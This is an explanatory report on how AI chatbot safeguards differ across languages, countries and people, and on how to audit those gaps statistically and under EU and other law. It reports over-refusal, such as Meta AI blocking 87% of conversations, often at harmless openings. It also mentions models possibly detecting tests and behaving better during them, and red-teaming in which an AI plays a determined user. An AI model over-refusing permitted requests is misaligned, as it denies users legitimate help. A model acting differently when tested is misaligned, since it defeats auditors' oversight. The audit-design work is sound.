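The claude.ai system prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. Other companies reach Claude through the API and write their own system prompts. Someone in Kano who uses a local health app built on Claude would depend on the app's developer to add suitable instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to do this, but a small company may lack the expertise. The gap between claude.ai and the API is probably narrower in practice than the test results suggest, because the tests left out some safeguards that Anthropic adds to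 released models, such as real-time monitoring.

According to the Opus 4.6 card, early versions of the model refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic traced the problem to prompts with images and reduced it in training. The finished model still refused more harmless requests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other four languages tested, and Anthropic reported this without describing a fix. That may have been reasonable, since the rates were about 1%. But if a company ranks faults by their effect on an overall score, a fault in one of seven languages counts a seventh as much as an equally severe fault in all seven.

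### Press attention and public scores

Meta said that media reports led it to add the American woman's fake nude to its matching bank, but not the Indian woman's. This is the clearest evidence that press attention affects protection. Microsoft similarly restricted Copilot's election answers after outside researchers published its errors.

The broader claim, that companies neglect languages because journalists do, is an inference, and the subject has had some international coverage. In March 2024, The Star's *Election misinformation is a problem in any language* warned that voters had fewer safeguards in languages other than English. People who read system cards closely may have other priorities. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and none of the article's 37 headings mentioned languages. However, Mowshowitz concentrated on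 what was new, so an unchanged language test might not have been given a heading.

Public rankings can also direct effort towards English. MLCommons, an industry group, grades chatbots on safety with a test called AILuminate. Version 1.0 covered only English, so it gave developers no reason to improve their safeguards in Swahili.

Translating a safety test like AILuminate would not be enough to reveal gaps between languages. AILuminate grades a system "Good" if it produces between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as a reference system. Suppose a translated version kept this scale, and the reference system gave violating answers 2% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Swahili. A chatbot with the same two rates would be graded "Good" in both languages, although Swahili speakers would get violating answers ten times as often.

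### Legal risk and market size

X blocked some of Grok's sexualised images only where they were illegal, so legal risk openly determined where at least one safeguard applied.

The law may also influence which dangers companies test for. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it describes how the company assesses "systemic" risks. Outside evaluators contribute to those assessments. These rules may help explain why expert red-teaming concentrates on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Anthropic would have reasons to test for these dangers without any law.

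There is less direct evidence that market size explains the gaps. Anthropic said it added Hindi because of how many people speak it, which is related to market size. YouTube offered likeness detection to creators who earned money from their videos long before it offered it to everyone. Neither company said it expected more revenue as a result. Anthropic's seven languages don't include Spanish, which is evidence against a simple commercial explanation because Spanish speakers are an enormous market.

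### Too few moderators

A shortage of moderators can leave people unprotected even when the rules and the software are the same for everyone. A platform may close reports that nobody reviews in time, as Meta's system did with the one about the Indian woman. If the number of reports stays steady and exceeds what reviewers can handle, the share that closes without review is roughly:

share closed = 1 − (reports reviewed per day / reports received per day)

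A hypothetical platform receives 1,200 reports a day in English and 1,200 in Romanian. Its reviewers can handle 1,100 of the English reports and 300 of the Romanian ones, so 8% of the English reports and 75% of the Romanian ones close without anyone seeing them. The Oversight Board did not establish that Meta's system closed the Indian woman's report because of a shortage of reviewers in any particular language.

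The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. Those counts can show which languages have hardly any moderators, but the number of reports per moderator would be a better measure of protection. A moderator listed under English may review posts from all over the world, and a small team may be enough for a language with few reports. The requirement also leaves out languages that are not official in the EU, such as Hausa and Hindi. It applies to platforms where people publish content, so it does not cover the people who review chatbot conversations.

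## How could uneven coverage be audited, and who can require it?

To audit uneven coverage, testers send comparable requests to an AI system and check whether its safeguards work equally well across languages, countries and people. Most studies vary only one of these factors. They can therefore miss cases where several weaknesses combine, such as a request in Hausa for fake content about a little-known politician.

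### Changing one factor at a time

The table shows six versions of one forbidden request, for a faked photograph of a politician taking a bribe.

| Version | Language | Country | Politician | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | United States | male senator | | baseline |
| B | Hausa | United States | male senator | A | language |
| C | English | Nigeria | male senator | A | country |
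| D | English | Nigeria | male councillor | C | prominence |
| E | English | Nigeria | female councillor | D | gender |
| F | Hausa | Nigeria | female councillor | E | language, for a little-known person |

An auditor who sent only A and F might find a large gap but could not tell which of the four differences caused it. F is still necessary, because weaknesses can combine. Suppose a system has one filter that detects senators' names in any language and another that detects bribery only in English. It would block versions A to E and let F through.

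Matched requests leave out harms that exist in only one place, so people in each country should also write local requests. In their Copilot audit of two elections, Stanusch and colleagues used 20 questions per election that had a counterpart for the other election and 30 that fitted only that election. Auditors should score the two sets separately, because the local requests may be harder in one country than in another.

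The same design works for election information. The National Democratic Institute, a Washington non-profit, advises volunteer election observers in its guide *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* to choose the chatbots that local voters use and ask each one the same questions in the same order in every language. For each answer, observers record the date and time, the language, the chatbot's version and the exact wording. They should test the chatbots as close together in time as possible, because an update between two tests could be mistaken for a difference between products.

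The guide recommends grading accuracy on several levels, because an answer can be true but incomplete. Observers also record whether the chatbot refuses to answer, whether a refusal points to an official source, and whether a company enforces its own election policy in one language but not another.

Observers who follow the guide in only one country cannot tell whether voters elsewhere get better answers. Groups in Ghana and Germany could find out by asking the same core questions, such as how to register and what identification to bring, in the same week. That would provide the Western comparison that the tests in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka lacked.

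### Choosing the people

Auditors could measure politicians' prominence by counting their press mentions over the past year, rather than by job title, which is a crude measure. They could then sort each country's politicians into bands by number of mentions and pick equal numbers of women and men at random from each band. They should count domestic and foreign press separately, since some politicians are famous only at home.

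Auditors should include private people in tests only with their consent. Reuters' reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves, and volunteers could do the same. Auditors who test requests about real politicians should keep the resulting images private. Sexualised requests should be limited to adults who have agreed to them.

### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a safeguard fails 3% of the time in English and 6% of the time in Hausa. The number of requests an auditor needs in each language to detect the gap is roughly:

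n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 at the usual significance level of 5%, which is the accepted risk of reporting a gap that does not exist. The value of z₂ is 0.84 at a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) / 0.0009, or about 750 requests per language.

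An audit that compares nine languages with English has nine chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one would be 37%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by nine, which raises z₁ to 2.77 and the number of requests to about 1,240 per language.

| Failure rate in English | Failure rate in the other language | Requests per language, one comparison | Requests per language, nine comparisons |
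|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 5,300 | 8,820 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 | 1,240 |
| 3% | 10% | 190 | 320 |

Detecting small gaps between languages takes a very large number of test requests. An audit of 100 requests per language can easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

The formula treats the English and Hausa requests as unrelated. If they are translations of each other and tend to fail together, the auditor can compare them in pairs and may need fewer requests. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two results, the 750 falls to about 530. Auditors seldom know this correlation in advance, so planning for 750 is safer.

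### Twenty requests about one person

Tests of likeness safeguards have the opposite problem, because requests about the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If a filter has a senator's name on its list, it may block all 20 requests about that senator, and the last 19 blocks reveal little that the first did not. The usual correction is:

effective number = total requests / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

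If an audit makes 20 requests about each of 50 people, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 requests give about as much information as 150 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)).

| People | Requests per person | Total requests | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

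An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore test more people with fewer requests each. Detecting a gap between 3% for national leaders and 10% for councillors takes about 190 effective requests per group. At five requests per person, that means 420 actual requests about 84 people in each group. Few countries have 84 national leaders, so the auditor would have to combine several countries or define the prominent group more broadly.

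With the same correlation, the 400 prompts about eight politicians in Princeton's weekly tests would count as about 25 independent prompts. The tests were good at detecting sudden changes in how a platform treated these eight people, but they provide much weaker evidence about politicians in general.

### Harmless requests and human graders

To measure over-refusal, an audit should pair every forbidden request with a harmless one in the same language, such as a request to brighten the councillor's official portrait.

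Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots in Canada but did not score them on over-refusal. They argue that competition already gives companies a reason to avoid it, because users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, while a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms somebody. This argument is reasonable for English speakers, who have many chatbots to choose from, but weaker for Hausa speakers, who may have no good alternative.

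Their results also show why harmless requests matter in an audit. Meta AI produced harmful content in only 5% of the test conversations, one of the best results. But it blocked 87% of the conversations outright, often at a harmless opening message, and could then lock the user out for 24 hours.

Native speakers can check an AI grader's results by reading only some of the answers. Suppose the grader labels 30 of 750 Hausa answers harmful and 720 safe, a failure rate of 4%. Native speakers check all 30 and agree. They also read a random 120 of the "safe" answers and find that three (2.5%) are harmful. At that rate, the grader missed about 18 harmful answers among the 720, which raises the estimated failure rate to 6.4%.

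This estimate is rough, because three errors in 120 could mean anywhere from about 4 to 50 missed failures. The auditor should report that range or have people read more answers. Checking only the 30 flagged answers could have revealed false alarms but not harm that the grader overlooked.

### An audit in English and French

The Canadian audit is a useful trial of several parts of this design. From May to June 2026, Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on ten kinds of harmful content, in English and French. They tested both the consumer websites and the APIs, except that Meta AI had no public API at the time. Of 420 valid conversations, 35% ended with the chatbot producing the harmful content in full. A second AI model played a determined user in each conversation, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter harmful content.

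| System | Failed in English | Failed in French |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, website | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini, API | 77% | 47% |
| ChatGPT, website | 33% | 43% |
| ChatGPT, API | 67% | 57% |
| Claude, website | 10% | 3% |
| Claude, API | 0% | 3% |
| Meta AI, website | 10% | 0% |

Protection depended far more on the chatbot than on the language. French speakers were about as well protected as English speakers, and on Gemini's API they were better protected. But French has an enormous amount of text available, so the result is weak evidence about protection in Canada's Indigenous languages.

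The audit was also too small to reliably detect gaps under roughly 30 to 35 percentage points, because each rate is based on about 30 conversations. Steel and colleagues consider Gemini's 30-point gap too large to be chance. In a single comparison of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap about 2% of the time. The evidence here is weaker than in that case, because the audit made seven comparisons and the 30 or so conversations behind each rate were repeated attempts at the same ten tasks.

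Protection can depend on whether a person uses a chatbot through its website or its API. When researchers tested both, ChatGPT failed in 38% of conversations on its website and 62% through the API. The website mostly used a smaller model than the one they had chosen for the API, so they could not tell whether extra safeguards or the different model explained the gap. An auditor can record which model a website lists, but cannot always choose it.

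### Products that change without notice

Google released a new version of Gemini during the audit, and Steel and colleagues ran the API tests again. The overall failure rate hardly moved, from 58% to 62%, but the results underneath it changed a great deal:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 58% | 62% |
| English | 57% | 77% |
| French | 60% | 47% |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
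| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

An audit of the older version would have found almost no language gap. The numbers are small, and some of these changes could be chance, but a certificate for "Gemini" based on the first test would soon have been out of date.

The same test can give different results even when the system has not been updated. When the researchers repeated a test on the same system, in the same language and with the same aim, the results disagreed in 27% of cases overall, 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude's API. Some of the variation arose because the AI model playing the user worded its messages differently each time. If a system fails a test one time in three, a single attempt will miss the fault 67% of the time, and three attempts will all miss it 30% of the time.

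Repeating a request shows how inconsistent the system is, but a new request usually adds more information about its overall failure rate. A sensible audit would therefore repeat perhaps a tenth of its requests several times and use its remaining tests for a variety of new ones.

The National Democratic Institute suggests testing chatbots every three months during the nine months before an election, and again afterwards if the result is disputed. Three months is a long gap because chatbots can change overnight, and Copilot's election filter weakened sharply within that time. Auditors could run a small fixed set of requests every week, as Princeton's researchers did, and repeat the full audit whenever the weekly results change.

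### Access and cost

Paying for access to chatbots need not be an obstacle to an audit. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API fees for roughly 26,000 requests, including failed attempts and the AI graders. That figure excludes salaries, the people who reviewed the transcripts, and the model that played the user, which ran on their university's own hardware.

In a larger audit, paying native speakers to read the answers would cost more than the software. With 1,240 answers in each of ten languages and two minutes per answer, reading everything once would take about 410 hours. Reading only the flagged answers and a sample of the others, 300 per language in all, would take 100 hours. Covering harmless requests as well would double the time.

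Consumer products are harder for auditors to access than paid APIs. Companies use phone checks and other defences against automated accounts, so opening a new account for every conversation is impractical. A reused account may carry memories from one test into the next. Steel and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs of this and found none, but they note that memory could still have affected the answers without leaving visible signs.

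Testers in Berlin who want to know what a chatbot tells users in Kano also need a Nigerian internet connection and perhaps a Nigerian phone number. Local partners can supply both, and the language skills too. The National Democratic Institute expects a very small number of trained researchers to be enough to test a chatbot in one country.

### Keeping the test from becoming the target

If auditors publish all their requests, a company can train its model to refuse those requests without making it safer in general. It could also add the 84 councillors in the test to a blocklist. Keeping the requests secret only partly solves this, because the company still receives them on its servers and could identify them later.

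A better defence is to use both old and new requests in every round. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate in Hausa falls from 10% to 2% on last year's requests, but only to 8% on new requests that proved as difficult as the old ones when auditors tried them on other models. The company has probably improved the chatbot's handling of the old requests more than its safeguards in Hausa generally. Auditors can do the same with languages and people by announcing a list of 40 languages, testing ten at random each round, and selecting new councillors each time.

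Outsiders need to be able to check an audit, so auditors can publish their method, their results and a sample of the requests, and give the complete set to a second research group. Companies also need to see the failures to fix them, so after each round auditors could give them the failed requests and stop using those requests in the main score.

None of this prevents a model from detecting a test and behaving better during it. Requests based on what local people actually ask should be harder to identify as tests than a standard set of translated prompts, but auditors cannot rule out detection.

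### Reporting the worst group

An average should always appear beside the result for the worst-protected group. In an invented audit of ten languages with 1,240 requests each, nine languages have a failure rate of 3% and the tenth has a rate of 12%. The report could give these figures:

| Measure | Failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten languages | 3.9% | ±0.3 points |
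| English | 3.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Worst language | 12.0% | ±1.8 points |

The average looks only slightly worse than English, although speakers of one language are four times as likely to get a harmful answer.

When an audit compares many groups, the one with the highest failure rate may rank worst partly by chance. If ten languages all had a true failure rate of 3% and the auditor sent only 100 requests in each, there would be a 57% chance that at least one language showed a measured rate of 6% or more. The auditor should therefore retest the apparent worst group with new requests before drawing conclusions. Combinations such as female councillors in Nigeria need the same retesting, since their samples are likely to be the smallest.

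### What EU law requires of chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such an audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including gender-based violence and threats to elections and fundamental rights. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the assessment must consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects, including when specific to a Member State".

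This wording could arguably require a company to consider Turkish speakers in Germany, because it does not limit the duty to official EU languages. But it does not require companies to test every language, publish a failure rate for each or make protection equal. A company might describe the issue in a few paragraphs and claim to have complied.

The Act also requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company pays for it, but the auditors must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and their fee cannot depend on the result. The auditors judge whether the company has met its legal duties. If their opinion is not "positive", they must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The audit could include the tests described above, but the Act does not require them.

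On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot may still fall under the risk assessment as a "related system". That argument seems easier to make for answers about elections than for faked photographs, which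 have little to do with search.

Copilot came under the same law because Microsoft built it into Bing, a designated search engine. Gemini's position is less clear because Google offers it on a separate website. Before ChatGPT's designation, *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) objected that chatbots with similar functions face different rules depending on how a company packages them.

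The Act requires very large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language where they use it. This requirement does not apply to search engines, so the designation as a search engine may exempt OpenAI from publishing the figures that would reveal a language gap.

### Who can see the results?

Companies must publish the results of their risk assessments no later than three months after they receive the audit report, so OpenAI's first assessment could stay private for more than a year. They may also remove confidential information and details that would weaken the security of their service.

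Published reports do not guarantee useful comparisons. A board of national regulators combines the companies' findings in an annual report, which is supposed to break down risks by country where applicable. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first of these reports for being largely descriptive and for not clearly linking its claims to particular sources. This would make it hard for a reader to trace the evidence on whether chatbots protected Romanian voters less well than voters elsewhere.

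Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. For example, they might ask OpenAI how often its safeguards block election questions in each language. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI summaries, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A company can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses, and the regulator then decides.

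Other qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that anyone can see in the service's interface. That rule suits public posts better than chatbot answers, which are each generated for one user. The Act does not specify whether researchers may collect such answers by sending thousands of automated questions.

The Commission can demand information itself. Stanusch and colleagues report that in March 2024 the Commission asked eight services, including Bing, YouTube and X, how they handled the risks of generative AI to elections, and that in May it asked Bing for internal documents about Copilot. The companies' replies are not public.

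### Rules for advanced models

The EU's AI Act regulates the models underneath chatbots. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the AI Act presumes a model meets these duties if it is part of a search engine or platform that already manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks emerge.

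From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. Rules about catastrophic misuse give companies a reason to test whether their models provide weapons instructions in many languages, but much less reason to check whether Hausa speakers get correct election dates or have harmless requests refused. Steel and colleagues similarly criticize the companies' own safety frameworks for covering catastrophic capabilities but not everyday harms.

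Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026, comes closer to addressing those everyday harms. It would place safety duties directly on consumer chatbots and create a commission to enforce them. Its categories include intimate images made without consent, but not wrong answers about voting.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers promised to strengthen multilingual testing. This promise fits the problem better than most laws do because it concerns languages and isn't limited to one country's users. But it is voluntary, and it will help only if companies publish which languages they test and what they find.

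Earlier voluntary commitments are a reason for caution. In 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. The National Democratic Institute reports that the companies struggled to keep many of the accord's commitments and did not renew it after that year. Canada has had a voluntary code for generative AI since 2023, but none of the four companies in the Canadian audit had signed it.

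| Rule or promise | Is it binding? | Which chatbots does it cover? | Does it protect users elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | yes | Copilot in Bing, and ChatGPT's search function from January 2027; others are unsettled | no, only against risks in the EU |
| AI Act's code of practice | no, but it helps show compliance with binding rules | those built on models whose developers signed | only indirectly |
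| Illinois audits | yes, from 2028 | those of large developers of advanced AI | only indirectly |
| Canada's bill | only if it becomes law | consumer chatbots offered in Canada | only indirectly |
| New Delhi promise | no | those of the companies that made it | yes, if they keep it |

The Digital Services Act binds foreign companies that serve EU users, but their risk assessments may not cover a councillor in Kano, Nigeria. She could still benefit if a company improves its refusal training in Hausa to protect Hausa speakers in Germany, because the same model serves both countries. Nothing will change in Nigeria if the company instead adds a filter that works only for users in the EU, much as X limited one of its blocks on Grok to certain countries.
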